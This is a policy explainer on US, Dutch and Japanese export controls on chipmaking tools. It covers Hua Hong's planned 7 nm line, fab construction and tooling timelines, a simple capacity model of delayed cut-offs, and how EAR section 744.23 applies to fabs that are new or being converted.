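# Why export controls on chipmaking tools reach new advanced fabs late

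## What is an advanced chip factory, and how are its tools controlled?

Export controls on chipmaking tools require companies to get their government's permission before shipping certain machines abroad. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan, home to the five largest toolmakers, use them to hold back China's production of advanced chips. The rules often reach a new factory only after many of its machines have arrived. Huali Microelectronics, the contract chipmaking business of China's second-largest chipmaker, Hua Hong, has been preparing a line in Shanghai for 7 nm chips, the generation China uses for artificial intelligence. It planned to start with a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to *US orders chip equipment companies to halt some shipments*, a Reuters report in The Standard. In April 2026 the US Commerce Department told several toolmakers to halt certain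 shipments to two Hua Hong plants, one of them apparently still under construction. The order bound only the companies that received it. The three governments had no common list that named the plants, and Hua Hong could still seek replacements from other foreign suppliers or from Chinese ones.

### The machines and who sells them

A chip factory, or fab, makes chips on discs of silicon called wafers, which are 300 mm across in every advanced fab. Many chip designers, including Nvidia, own no fabs and pay contract manufacturers to make their chips. The main contract manufacturers are TSMC in Taiwan and, within China, SMIC. Machines account for 70–80% of the capital cost of an advanced fab, according to *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire, 2025), testimony to Congress by a former White House and State Department official.

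Five companies sell an estimated 80–85% of all this equipment: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. The estimate comes from *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP on its investigation into sales to China. Each company earned between 36% and 44% of its 2024 revenue in China, according to the committee's *New Investigation Reveals U.S. and Allied Companies Boosted the CCP's Semiconductor Industry* (2025).

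A wafer goes through the same short cycle repeatedly as the chip is built up in layers. A coating machine spreads a light-sensitive film, the resist, over the wafer. A lithography scanner projects the pattern of one layer onto the film through a mask, and a developer dissolves part of the film, leaving the pattern. Etching machines cut the pattern into the material underneath. Deposition machines add new films, sometimes one layer of atoms at a time, and cleaning machines remove residue between steps. Inspection machines detect defects and check dimensions. The committee counted over a hundred different pieces of equipment used to make a single chip, but a few types matter most for export controls.

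| Tool type | What it does | Main suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | Prints the pattern of each layer with light | ASML (Netherlands), about 83% of the market; Nikon and Canon (Japan), mostly in older generations |
| Coating and developing | Spreads the resist and develops the printed pattern | Tokyo Electron (Japan), about 89% of the market in 2022 |
| Etching | Cuts the pattern into the wafer | Lam Research and Applied Materials (US); Tokyo Electron (Japan) |
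| Deposition | Adds thin films | Applied Materials and Lam Research (US); Tokyo Electron (Japan) |
| Inspection and measurement | Finds defects and checks dimensions | KLA and Applied Materials (US) |

The steps run in series, so a fab that lacks one type of machine cannot finish a wafer. In lithography, for example, the scanner only exposes the wafer, and a separate machine called the track coats and develops it. The track has to match the scanner mechanically and thermally, and chipmakers buy the two together, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (2026). The pair also needs a laser light source and a suitable resist. Chinese suppliers hold under 1% of the market for the resist that immersion scanners use.

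Chinese toolmakers have made more progress outside lithography, but McGuire estimated in November 2025 that a fab with only Chinese equipment could probably make nothing more advanced than 90 nm chips, a generation that first went on sale in 2004. According to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), a state-owned company in Shanghai was starting to produce immersion lithography scanners in July 2026, with about five planned for that year and roughly 20 for 2027. Hua Hong was among the expected customers. The machines still needed testing and remained far behind ASML's. Five would be less than 4% of ASML's yearly output of such scanners.

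A government can therefore stop a production line by blocking one type of machine, provided that every capable supplier of that type stops selling it. The United States cannot do this alone in etching or deposition, because Japan's Tokyo Electron can fill orders that its American competitors, Lam Research and Applied Materials, have to turn down. The industry calls this backfill. In lithography, the decision lies almost entirely with the Netherlands.

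### What "7 nm" means

"7 nm" names a generation of chipmaking process. The number once corresponded to a length on the chip, but now it gives only a rough idea of how densely the chip is packed with transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing. Each generation fits more transistors into the same area and does the same work with less power. TSMC began 7 nm production in 2018 and has since reached 2 nm, according to the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, published in June 2026. US export rules count logic chips (processors, as opposed to memory) as advanced from the 16/14 nm generation onwards, so 7 nm chips are well past the threshold.

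The finest patterns are the hardest to print, and the best scanners print them with extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), which has a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Only ASML makes these machines, and the Dutch government has never allowed one to be exported to China, under an arrangement that Washington pressed for in 2019. Older machines use deep ultraviolet light (DUV), which has a wavelength of 193 nm in the models relevant here. Immersion DUV scanners keep a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which lets them print smaller patterns than dry scanners can. An immersion scanner costs nearly $90 million, compared with more than $200 million for ASML's most advanced EUV systems, according to TrendForce (2026).

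A single exposure on an immersion scanner is too coarse for the densest layers of a 7 nm chip, so chipmakers use multiple patterning. In the simplest version, the fab splits a dense pattern across two or more masks and prints them in turn, placing each set of lines in the gaps left by the one before. In another version, the fab prints a single coarse set of lines, and deposition machines coat the sides of each line with a thin film. Etching machines then remove the original lines but leave the film on both sides of each, which doubles the number of lines without a second exposure. The fab uses further masks to trim these lines into shape.

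This slows production and lowers yield. According to a published comparison cited by Tom's Hardware, a 7 nm process without EUV needs roughly 19 masks for multiple patterning in the chip's lower layers, while a comparable process with EUV needs about 10. Each extra pass uses scanner time and can introduce errors. The research firm SemiAnalysis has estimated that SMIC's 7 nm wafers have around twice the defect density of TSMC's wafers on two slightly newer processes. A Chinese 7 nm line therefore needs more etching and deposition than a foreign one for the same output, and it cannot run without immersion scanners.

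ASML holds 98.7% of the market for immersion lithography machines, according to the AI Futures Project. In late 2023, the Dutch government blocked exports of ASML's three most advanced immersion models to all of China. An older model, the NXT:1980i, can also make 7 nm chips, and Chinese fabs could keep buying it as long as they were not on record as advanced.

AI chips perform many simple calculations in parallel, so their speed depends heavily on how many transistors fit on them and how much power those transistors draw. Without EUV machines, China can use a new 7 nm line to make more AI chips, but not much better ones. When Reuters reported on Hua Hong's plans, SMIC was the only Chinese company with working 7 nm production. Huawei, which designs China's leading AI chips, was planning to move part of its production from SMIC to Hua Hong.

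Current AI chip volumes are small enough that a second producer could matter, although outsiders don't seem to know them well. The US government assessed that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips in 2025. The House Select Committee on the CCP cited another analysis, which estimated that a stockpile of memory would allow 800,000 of a single model, falling to around 300,000 in 2026 if memory stayed scarce. (The committee expected US companies to produce and deploy over 14 million in the United States in 2025.) If that analysis is right about memory, making more 7 nm wafers would not increase AI chip output proportionally.

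### Three kinds of control

The US controls exports through licences, which are government permissions that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, grants or refuses. Officials review some applications under a presumption of denial, which means they start from refusal and the exporter has to persuade them otherwise. They review others case by case, with no fixed starting point. In October 2022, BIS issued the first broad rule on chipmaking tools, which set a presumption of denial for most applications but left case-by-case review for plants in China whose owners are American or come from certain partner countries (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022).

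A tool may need an export licence because of what it is, how it will be used or who is buying it. Export lawyers call these list-based, end-use and end-user controls. *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the same terms.

Controls on a tool apply countrywide, so they cover every buyer in China, whatever it makes. EUV scanners are the clearest example, and US countrywide controls now cover over three dozen types of tool. Officials don't need to find out what a particular fab is doing, so even a fab that nobody has noticed cannot buy a controlled tool. But BIS confined these controls to tools that only advanced production needs, to spare older production. They therefore leave out many machines that work equally well on 7 nm and 28 nm lines, which the committee calls "node-agnostic".

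An end-use control is meant to cover those ordinary machines. A 28 nm fab in China may buy an American etching machine without a licence, but the same machine needs one if it is going to a fab that makes advanced-node chips. The control therefore depends on somebody knowing which chips the fab makes. BIS can settle the question for a particular company with an is-informed letter, which immediately imposes the licence requirement on whoever receives it. BIS sent such letters about Hua Hong in April 2026.

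The main control on named buyers is the Entity List, the US register of organisations that may receive controlled items only under licence. BIS added SMIC in December 2020, but on loose terms. It set a presumption of denial only for equipment "uniquely required" for chips at 10 nm and below, and reviewed everything else case by case. A listing also covers only the organisations it names. In September 2025 BIS extended listings to companies in which a listed organisation owns at least half, but it suspended that rule for a year from 10 November 2025. When McGuire testified that November, Huali was among the unlisted Chinese companies he wanted added.

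US export controls apply to a foreign-made machine only if US law has jurisdiction over it, which can happen in two ways. Under the de minimis threshold, the machine is covered if controlled US parts make up more than a set share of it. Under the foreign direct product rule, it is covered if US technology or equipment was used to make it. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024) describes two foreign direct product rules that BIS wrote for chipmaking in December 2024, one for advanced tools and one for Entity List companies involved in advanced production. In principle these rules cover a very wide range of machines, because practically every complex machine contains a chip and practically every chip is made with some help from American tools. But BIS exempted 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, so a machine that a Dutch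 company's subsidiary builds in Malaysia can fall under the rules, while one from the Netherlands does not.

The controls came in three main steps. In October 2022 BIS introduced its first countrywide controls on tools for advanced chips, along with the end-use control and a licence requirement for Americans who support advanced production in China. A year later it added more types of tool, a formal definition of "advanced-node integrated circuits" and a de minimis threshold of zero for one class of lithography machine (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). In December 2024 it added the two foreign direct product rules, as well as 24 types of equipment, three types of software and 140 Entity List entries, by the count in Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024).

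### Fab lag

Fab lag is the time between the first delivery of tools for a new advanced line and the date when all supplier countries stop supplying that line. The term has no legal standing. It applies to tools that ordinary fabs can still buy, because a countrywide control on a tool blocks its sale to a new line from the start. Fab lag consists of four delays with different causes.

Officials first have to notice the fab. This is hard when a plant is converting from older chips, because it looks much the same from outside and keeps ordering much of the same equipment. Huali described Fab 6, one of the two plants in the April 2026 letters, on its website as a 28/22 nm facility, and did not mention the other plant there. If officials learn of a line before its first tools arrive, the time taken to notice it adds nothing to the lag.

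Deciding to act also takes time. McGuire told Congress in November 2025 that Huali was developing a 7 nm process, and the letters went out about five months later. Those five months are only a rough guide to how long the decision took, because officials may have had the same information earlier or may have wanted better evidence than a witness's table.

A decision issued as an is-informed letter takes legal effect on receipt, which is the letter's main advantage. A published rule takes longer to draft and may give companies time to adjust. Most of the October 2023 rule, for example, came into force 30 days after publication. But a rule binds everyone. The Standard noted that BIS has not always turned its recent letters into regulations, and until it does, a toolmaker without a letter has only the general end-use control to go by.

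The other supplier countries have to follow with controls under their own laws. The Netherlands restricted ASML's best immersion scanners about a year after the first broad US rule on tools. In October 2024 the two leaders of the House committee wrote privately to the Dutch and Japanese governments that joint controls would lose their effect if they "take a year or more to update". Both countries restrict some tools for advanced Chinese fabs, but neither has matched the US ban on supplying those fabs with any tool, so the delay continues for fabs that only the United States has cut off.

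## How long does a fab take to equip, and how much does a late cut-off miss?

A new fab in China typically starts production a little under two years after construction begins. Putting up the building takes most of that time. The first tools arrive in the last few months, and a large fab then keeps buying tools for several years. If a cut-off comes a year after the first delivery, a small line may therefore already have every tool it needs, while a large fab may have only about a quarter of what it plans to buy.

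### From construction to full output

The work starts with the shell, the building that will house the machines. The shell accounts for 20–40% of a new fab's capital cost, according to *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a study of how long fabs take to build. Contractors then fit out the cleanroom, the dust-free hall where the machines stand, and install the power, gas and water supplies. Once the tools arrive, each has to be connected to those supplies. A large fab can have 2,000 tools with about 50 connections each, according to a fab builder's presentation reported in Semiconductor Digest. Engineers then qualify each tool by running test wafers through it until the results meet the specification for its step. Once the fab has produced its first complete wafers, it ramps up by adding tools and raising its output.

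VerWey found that new Chinese fabs in 2010–2020 took an average of 675 days from the start of construction to the start of production, compared with 918 days for American fabs. These figures leave out permits and other preparations. Foreign companies such as Samsung own most of the large advanced fabs in China, but the Chinese company Hua Hong has built at about the same speed or faster.

*Shanghai's biggest invested chip plant to start trial output* (Shine) gives the construction dates for Fab 6, Hua Hong's Shanghai plant. *半导体设备国产化专题二* (Yang, 2019) gives the date of the first wafers. It is a broker's study of tool purchases by an unnamed "Company H" whose budget, capacity and schedule match Fab 6's. Hua Hong's other recent projects are two lines in Wuxi, near Shanghai, which make older kinds of chips. DIGITIMES gives the construction dates for both.

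| | Fab 6, Shanghai | Wuxi, first line | Wuxi, second line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction begins | End of 2016 | March 2018 | June 2023 |
| First tools arrive | May 2018 | June 2019 | Planned for late 2024 |
| First wafers or start of production | October 2018 | September 2019 (expected) | December 2024 |
| Months from construction to first wafers | 22 | 18 | 18 |
| Planned capacity, wafers a month | 40,000 in 2022 | 40,000 by end of 2022 | 83,000 |

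Tools moved into Fab 6 after about 17 months, and the first wafers followed five months later. SemiMedia (2019) reported that Hua Hong expected to begin trial production on its first Wuxi line three months after the first lithography machine arrived. Yuan reported that the company planned to start production on the second line in 2025, but TrendForce recorded the line's opening on 10 December 2024.

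The ramp-up takes longer than everything before it. Hua Hong Semiconductor's *Commencement of construction of Hua Hong's newest base* set out a plan to go from 10,000 wafers a month at the end of 2019 to 40,000 three years later. Li's *China specialty foundry Hua Hong Grace rides 40nm low-power process* (2026) reports that output at Wuxi was still rising in June 2026, about 18 months after the second line opened.

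Fabs also buy their tools in stages. By May 2019, Fab 6 had bought more than 400 tools for its first 10,000 wafers a month, by Yang's count. Yang expected the fab to add capacity for another 10,000 wafers a month each year, with each addition costing about 7 billion yuan (then $1 billion), and thought bidding for the second batch of tools would probably start in 2019, after the fab produced its first wafers.

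Fabs order tools well before delivery, but the lead time varies a lot. In August 2021, during a worldwide chip shortage, the wait for chipmaking tools had grown to 14 months, according to research listed by the brokerage analysts Yang, Yu and Wang (2021). With that wait, a fab on Fab 6's schedule would have had to order its first tools about three months after breaking ground. The wait is presumably shorter in calmer markets, but it may have lengthened again, since Zhou and Li (2026) described equipment sales as repeatedly reaching new highs. Because the exporter needs the licence when it ships the tool, a cut-off can stop machines that a fab has already ordered and partly paid for.

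Qualification can also take much longer than the few months between the first tools and the first wafers, especially when the supplier is new. Yang and Tao (2021) report in *半导体设备国产化专题十* that the Chinese toolmaker Kingsemi sent coating and developing machines to Huali and to the memory maker YMTC in the second half of 2018. Huali's machine passed its tests around a year later, in September 2019, and YMTC finished testing its machine in April 2021. A fab that replaces a familiar American tool with an unfamiliar one may face a similar delay, although machines from Tokyo Electron, which Chinese fabs already use widely, should take less time to qualify.

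### Converting a working line

A fab that already makes 28 nm chips can convert to a more advanced process without building a new shell or cleanroom, and most of the connections are already in place. It also has many of the tools it needs, although some need upgrades and others are not precise enough for the finest layers. VerWey's averages cover only fabs on new sites, so they don't show how long a conversion takes. The fab still has to develop the new process, buy the missing tools and qualify everything again, and developing the process could easily take longer than installing the machines.

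The converted line makes fewer wafers with the same tools because each 7 nm wafer goes through more steps. In multiple patterning, every lithography step comes with about four etching steps and two deposition steps, according to the Chinese brokerage Huaxi Securities (华西证券). Yang and Tao cite figures from the toolmaker AMEC showing that etching steps nearly triple between 28 nm and 5 nm. Huaxi Securities estimates that a 7 nm line costs 2.4 times as much as a 28 nm line.

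That ratio gives a rough estimate of how much 7 nm capacity a converted 28 nm line could have. If a 7 nm wafer needs 2.4 times as much equipment as a 28 nm wafer, tools for 10,000 wafers a month at 28 nm would be enough for about 4,200 at 7 nm. This assumes that the ratio of costs also holds for the number of tools. The estimate could be too low, since each 7 nm tool is more expensive, or too high if the old line lacks some type of machine. Even so, it is similar to the few thousand wafers a month that Huali planned to start with, and a fab could reach that output without buying a complete new set of tools.

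To go beyond that, the fab would mostly need more etching and deposition machines. Tokyo Electron sells both, and CSET found that China's share of the dry-etching market rose by eight percentage points between 2019 and 2024. The fab would lose some of its older business, since every tool it moves to 7 nm work stops making 28 nm chips.

Export controls are harder to apply in time to a converted fab than to a new one. The most useful tools may have arrived years earlier, when the fab had no advanced process and nobody had reason to object. Fab lag excludes those earlier purchases, so even a short lag can leave a converted fab with most of the tools it needs.

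### When outsiders can tell

Satellite images can show a new fab's shell but not which chips it is for, so tool orders are more informative. Yang and Tao used a public Chinese tender website to count purchases at four large fabs, including Huali's second-phase project, which matches Fab 6, and found over 600 etching machines and nearly 90 lithography machines in total. Such records can show that a fab is buying an unusual amount of etching equipment for its number of lithography machines, which would suggest multiple patterning. But they cannot prove it, and a fab that expects controls has good reason to keep its purchases off a public website. Commercial databases don't fill the gap. The OECD, which uses two of the main ones to study chip factories, warns that they have substantial limitations.

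A company's plans may become public earlier than any evidence from its tools. Yang described Company H's line as a 28–14 nm project in May 2019, seven months after the line's first wafers. Under today's US rules, 14 nm logic chips count as advanced, so an official who read that report would have had a reason to watch the fab. But a plan to make 14 nm chips is weak evidence of what a line is doing now. The toolmakers probably know more than anyone else outside the fab. McGuire says allied companies keep staff on site at advanced Chinese fabs. Engineers who install and adjust machines will often be able to guess which process the machines are for.

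Physical proof of what a fab can make comes last. In 2023 the analysis firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's new Mate 60 Pro phone, which was already on sale, and confirmed that SMIC had made the processor on its second-generation 7 nm process (James, *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card*). Such an analysis shows a chip's materials and dimensions but cannot identify the machines that made it, according to TechInsights' *SMIC's Next Generation Process*.

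Fab 6's budget gives a rough idea of how much a fab has committed by then. Shine put the total investment at 38.7 billion yuan. If each of the four steps of 10,000 wafers costs the 7 billion yuan that Yang expected for the later ones, the tools come to 28 billion, or 72% of the total. That fits McGuire's range of 70–80% and leaves a plausible amount for the building. On that estimate, the fab had committed roughly a quarter of its tool budget when it produced its first wafers. By the time somebody has bought a chip from the line and taken it apart, the fab may also have ordered the tools for the second step, which would bring the share to about half.

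A line of a few thousand wafers a month has no such later steps unless the company expands it. The company has to buy at least one of every type of machine before it can produce the first wafer, and those machines may be most of what the line will need. If governments waited for proof, the company would have spent nearly the whole tool budget before they acted. To stop a small line, they have to act on intelligence, supplier information or public plans, and accept that they will sometimes be wrong.

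### A simple model of a late cut-off

A fab's output depends on whichever type of tool it has too few of. Suppose a line needs rᵢ tools of type i for every 1,000 wafers a month and has received Dᵢ of them. Its capacity, in thousands of wafers a month, is then

capacity = the smallest Dᵢ / rᵢ across all types of tool.

In this example with invented numbers, a line for 10,000 wafers a month needs 8 scanners and 20 inspection tools, so r is 0.8 for scanners and 2 for inspection tools. The fab has enough of everything else, and these two types of tool arrive evenly over 12 months.

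In month 6 the United States stops its companies from supplying the line. This blocks the inspection tools but not the scanners, which come from the Netherlands. At the end of the year the fab has all 8 scanners, enough for 10,000 wafers a month, but only 10 inspection tools, enough for 5,000. This limits its capacity to 5,000 and leaves half of its scanning capacity unused. If another country's suppliers replace all the missing inspection tools on the original schedule, the fab can process 10,000 wafers a month, and the American cut-off changes only who supplies the tools.

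Now suppose that allied companies fully replace the American ones until their governments also stop all sales to the line. The table shows the line's final capacity in wafers a month.

| US cut-off | Allies stop at the same time | Allies stop 3 months later | Allies stop 6 months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 3 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 7,500 |
| Month 6 | 5,000 | 7,500 | 10,000 |
| Month 9 | 7,500 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

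If other suppliers can fully replace American tools (full backfill), only the total fab lag matters, whichever government causes it. Each month of delay then adds about 830 wafers a month of capacity. Without backfill, capacity depends only on the date of the American cut-off, because the line can't use its extra scanners. Most of the dispute over how much allied delay matters is therefore about how well other suppliers can replace American tools.

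Assuming that foreign suppliers could replace all the blocked inspection tools probably understates the effect of the controls. The American companies KLA and Applied Materials and Japan's Hitachi High-Tech together held 80% of the world market for measuring equipment when Yang and Tao wrote in 2021. Chinese suppliers provided less than 5% of the measuring tools at the four fabs. If foreign suppliers could replace only half of the blocked tools, a US cut-off in month 6 and an allied cut-off in month 12 would leave the fab with 15 inspection tools and a capacity of 7,500.

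Waiting times weaken backfill further. A fab that orders replacements on the day of the cut-off has to wait for them, unless a supplier has machines in stock or diverts them from another customer. If the wait is three months and the allies act six months after the cut-off, the fab gets only three months of replacement deliveries. If the wait were 14 months, as in 2021, the fab would get no new replacements even if the allies took a full year to act. A fab that expects the cut-off can avoid this wait by ordering from both suppliers in advance.

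The next table uses real tool counts from Yang's figures for the first 10,000 wafers a month at Fab 6. It divides that capacity by the number of tools of each type to show which deliveries matter most.

| Tool type | Tools bought | Monthly wafers per tool |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | 7 | 1,430 |
| Coating and developing | 9 | 1,110 |
| Etching | 45 | 220 |
| Chemical vapour deposition | 58 | 170 |
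| Inspection and measurement | 164 | 60 |

These numbers don't change the model's results as long as tools arrive evenly, since half the tools still give half the capacity. However, one lithography machine supports as many wafers as about 23 inspection tools. A few early shipments can provide all the lithography machines a line needs, while inspection tools keep arriving in large numbers and give officials more chances to interrupt them. But inspection tools come in several types. Yang and Tao count eight main classes of measuring equipment, so a fab could have 150 of its 164 tools and still be unable to run properly because it lacks one class.

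The 8 scanners in the example may also be more than a 7 nm line of this size needs. *NXT:1980Di immersion scanner for 7nm and 5nm production nodes* (de Graaf, Weichselbaum et al., 2016) reports that ASML's NXT:1980Di, a version of the older immersion scanner that most Chinese fabs can still buy, exposes up to 275 wafers an hour. A 7 nm process without EUV uses roughly 19 multiple-patterning masks, so 10,000 wafers a month would need about 190,000 exposures. One scanner at full speed could do that in 691 hours, just within a 30-day month. A real line needs several, because the chip has other layers and scanners stop for maintenance, test wafers and mask changes. If 5 were enough and the fab still received 8 over the year, it would have all the scanners it needed by the middle of month 8, and a Dutch cut-off after that would take away only spare machines.

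A converted line starts with tools already in place. Suppose the line in the example inherits 12 suitable inspection tools and buys the other 8 over the year. A cut-off in month 6 then leaves it with 16 tools and a capacity of 8,000, compared with 5,000 for the new line. Even a cut-off before the first new delivery would leave it with a capacity of 6,000.

For a large fab, the speed of expansion gives a quicker estimate. Fab 6 planned to add 10,000 wafers a month of capacity each year, so a year of fab lag would mean missing about that much capacity at 28 nm, or roughly 4,200 wafers a month at 7 nm by the cost ratio above. If a fab expanded at the same speed at 7 nm, a year's lag would involve more machines and more money, and might draw more attention from governments.

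### What the model leaves out

The model measures output in wafers, not working chips. If half the chips on each wafer fail, 5,000 wafers a month yield as many working chips as 2,500 perfect wafers. The limit is also less strict than the formula suggests, because a fab with too few inspection tools can keep running by checking a smaller share of its wafers. It would then find faults later and throw away more chips. In the example, the fab with 10 inspection tools might start well over 5,000 wafers a month, although it would waste some of them.

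Even tools of the same type are not fully interchangeable. Chipmakers tune a group of scanners to one another so that a wafer can go through any of them, but using different scanners for different layers nearly doubles the alignment error between layers compared with using one machine throughout, according to ChinaTalk's *Litho World & Commerce*. Multiple patterning leaves little room for such errors, so a fab that gathers scanners of different models and ages may get less from them than their number implies. The first Chinese immersion scanners will add little for now, because buyers will use them in 2026 to validate production lines rather than for volume output, according to Tom's Hardware.

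The model treats a delivered machine as permanent capacity, but tools wear out, and a machine that lacks a needed spare part adds no capacity. A cut-off that includes parts and servicing can therefore reduce the output of tools already in place.

The model also leaves out some things that would help the fab, such as a company's ability to move tools between lines. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) argue in *Fab Whack-A-Mole* that a Chinese company can have tools delivered to a warehouse or an unrestricted fab and later install them wherever it likes. In the example, 4 inspection tools from a sister plant would raise capacity from 5,000 to 7,000. A cut-off aimed at a single building therefore achieves less than the model predicts if the owner has other fabs nearby that can still buy tools.

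Fabs can also bring orders forward when they expect a ban, as Patel and colleagues say Chinese buyers did after the first broad controls. If the fab in the example learns in month 3 that a ban is likely and gets its suppliers to deliver twice as fast, it will have 15 inspection tools by month 6 instead of 10. That would give it capacity for 7,500 wafers a month, the same as if it had kept to its original schedule and the United States had acted three months later.

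## When does a new fab become controlled under US rules?

US rules can cover a new Chinese fab before it makes any advanced chips, but the main rule depends on what each seller knows. A seller with good reason to believe that a fab makes only older chips may ship ordinary tools there without a licence. BIS can require a licence by writing to the seller, publishing a rule or listing the fab's owner, even before production begins. The American part of fab lag therefore comes mainly from the time officials take to find the production line and decide to act.

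### Section 744.23

The end-use control on advanced fabs is section 744.23 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern exports of commercial goods with possible military uses. BIS's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* gives the text as last amended in January 2025. The section applies to "items subject to the EAR", meaning American goods and the foreign-made goods over which the United States claims jurisdiction. It applies only when the destination is in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo.

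If the seller knows that a building there produces advanced-node chips, any such item for developing or producing chips in that building needs a licence, even if it isn't on the US control list. If the seller knows that the building makes chips but doesn't know whether any of them are advanced, only the chip-related equipment, materials, software and technology on the list need a licence. That still includes ordinary etching and deposition machines, which normally need no licence for China.

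Under the regulations, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen, and BIS can infer it when a seller ignores or avoids the facts. The table shows how the rule applies to an American company that wants to sell an ordinary etching machine to a Chinese chipmaker.

| What the seller knows about the building | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| It makes advanced chips | Yes |
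| It makes chips, but the seller does not know which kind | Yes |
| It makes only older chips, and the machine is for those | No |
| It makes only older chips, but the machine is for a planned 7 nm line | Yes, on BIS's reading |
| It makes nothing yet, and the seller does not know what it will make | Probably, on BIS's reading |

The gap is in the third row, because a seller can sincerely hold that belief and be wrong. When toolmakers complained that they could not always find out what a fab made, BIS (2023) replied that the rule on unknown fabs would affect Chinese companies less if they were open about their capabilities. That gives an honest 28 nm fab a reason to document its process, but it also encourages a fab with an undisclosed 7 nm plan to present itself as a 28 nm fab.

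A seller cannot rely on a buyer's written assurance alone. BIS called such statements good practice but expected sellers to weigh everything they learn in the normal course of business, and warned that "self-blinding", or deliberately avoiding information, is itself a violation. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *BIS Further Targets China's Ability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) lists eight red flags, or warning signs, that the agency added in December 2024. They include an order from an older fab for equipment designed for advanced chips, an order for a customised machine from a distributor that has no factory, and a new customer whose senior engineers overlap with those of a company on the Entity List.

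These help most with specialised tools, many of which already need a licence for every buyer in China. An ordinary etching machine creates no such mismatch. A toolmaker might notice a customer ordering far more etching machines than a 28 nm line needs, but if the customer splits the order among Lam Research, Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron, none of them sees the whole order.

Sellers can also reach different conclusions about the same fab. Several asked BIS to publish a list of advanced fabs, partly because a careful company could lose a sale to a less careful one. BIS said it also generally preferred to name buyers on the Entity List, but that any list would be incomplete and sellers would still have to check buyers not on it. Another commenter warned that companies could abandon lawful sales because they cannot be sure the sales are allowed.

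BIS can sometimes approve a sale that requires a licence. For Chinese-owned fabs, it starts from a presumption of denial, and no licence exceptions (standing exemptions) apply. But the BIS text provides for case-by-case review when a foreign-made item does the same job and needs no licence under the section. An American company that sells etching machines can use this to argue that a refusal would only shift the sale to Tokyo Electron.

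A parallel rule, section 744.6, restricts what Americans may do with goods outside the EAR, such as machines shipped from the Netherlands. eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* requires Americans to get a licence before shipping such goods to an advanced Chinese-owned fab or servicing them there. The rule exempts individuals who work for companies based in the United States or in allied countries, including the Netherlands and Japan. An American engineer at ASML or Tokyo Electron can therefore install that company's machines in an advanced Chinese fab without breaking section 744.6.

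### What counts as a facility

Section 744.23 applies to individual buildings rather than whole companies. BIS's *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2023) describes a semiconductor fabrication facility as a building where production at the restricted level occurs. If a company makes 14 nm chips in one building and 28 nm chips in another on the same campus, BIS treats the buildings as two facilities. A seller may supply the 28 nm building without a licence but must take care that the tools are for that building.

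If an advanced line and an older line share one building, the rule covers the whole building. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Publishes FAQs for Export Controls on Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Items* (2022) concludes that even a tool meant only for the older line then needs a licence. A company that openly starts a small 7 nm line inside a large 28 nm fab therefore risks losing American supplies for the whole fab, which gives it a reason to keep the new line secret or put it in a separate building.

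Putting the new fab in a separate building keeps the old fab's supplies flowing, and the company can then move machines across the campus. The EAR treat a change in an item's end use or end user within a country as a transfer, and section 744.23 covers transfers. On a plain reading, a Chinese fab therefore needs a licence to move an American machine from 28 nm to 7 nm work, even if the machine stays in the same room. But BIS has little chance of seeing a Chinese company break this rule on its own premises.

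BIS made the building test somewhat stricter in December 2024. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub, if a building is physically connected to one where advanced production occurs, as with two linked SMIC buildings in Shanghai, sellers must treat both as a single facility unless BIS advises otherwise. Unconnected buildings on the same campus remain separate.

### Fabs that have not started advanced production

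Section 744.23 refers to a facility where production of advanced-node chips "occurs". A lawyer could argue that this wording excludes a building that has made nothing yet. BIS clarified the point mainly in its revised rule of October 2023 and in *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for “Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items”* (2023), published that December. Together they give a fairly clear answer for most research fabs, a probable answer for planned conversions and buildings under construction, and no answer for some pilot lines.

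None of the December answers mentions a building under construction. Read literally, the section would not apply to an empty cleanroom, since even the rule on unknown fabs refers to a building where chip production "occurs". On that reading, a company could buy every American tool for a 7 nm fab without a licence, provided they all arrived before the fab processed its first wafer.

BIS seems to read the rule as covering a fab before it starts production. A commenter asked in 2023 whether a seller needs a licence when it cannot confirm what a fab produces. BIS said yes, if the seller knows that its equipment will be used for chips in China but does not know whether those chips "are or will be" advanced. That answer does not depend on whether the fab is already running. The definition of knowledge also includes future events, and the section applies to goods "destined for" a restricted use.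 The better reading is therefore that the rule covers a fab that is not yet running, although a court might give more weight to the word "occurs".

**A planned conversion.** A working 28 nm fab clearly produces chips, so the only question is whether its plan to make advanced ones counts. BIS told another commenter that the control does not apply if the seller knows its ordinary tools "will be used only" at a facility that makes older chips. A seller can't claim to know this after learning of a plan to make 7 nm chips in that building, especially if the seller knows the machine is for the 7 nm line.

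A seller who has installed and repaired 28 nm tools in a fab for years, and has heard nothing about the plan to convert it, has good evidence that the next order is for 28 nm too. The section depends on what the seller knew at the time of export, so a delivery made in good faith stays lawful after the fab converts. This is the most useful case for a Chinese chipmaker and the hardest for BIS to prove against a seller.

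The EAR distinguish production from development, which includes every stage before serial production, such as prototypes and pilot production. BIS excluded buildings where only development happens, mainly to avoid covering offices that design phone chips for manufacture elsewhere. But it included research fabs that "may not engage in volume manufacturing". In December, it confirmed that a facility includes places where early manufacturing steps or late product engineering occur.

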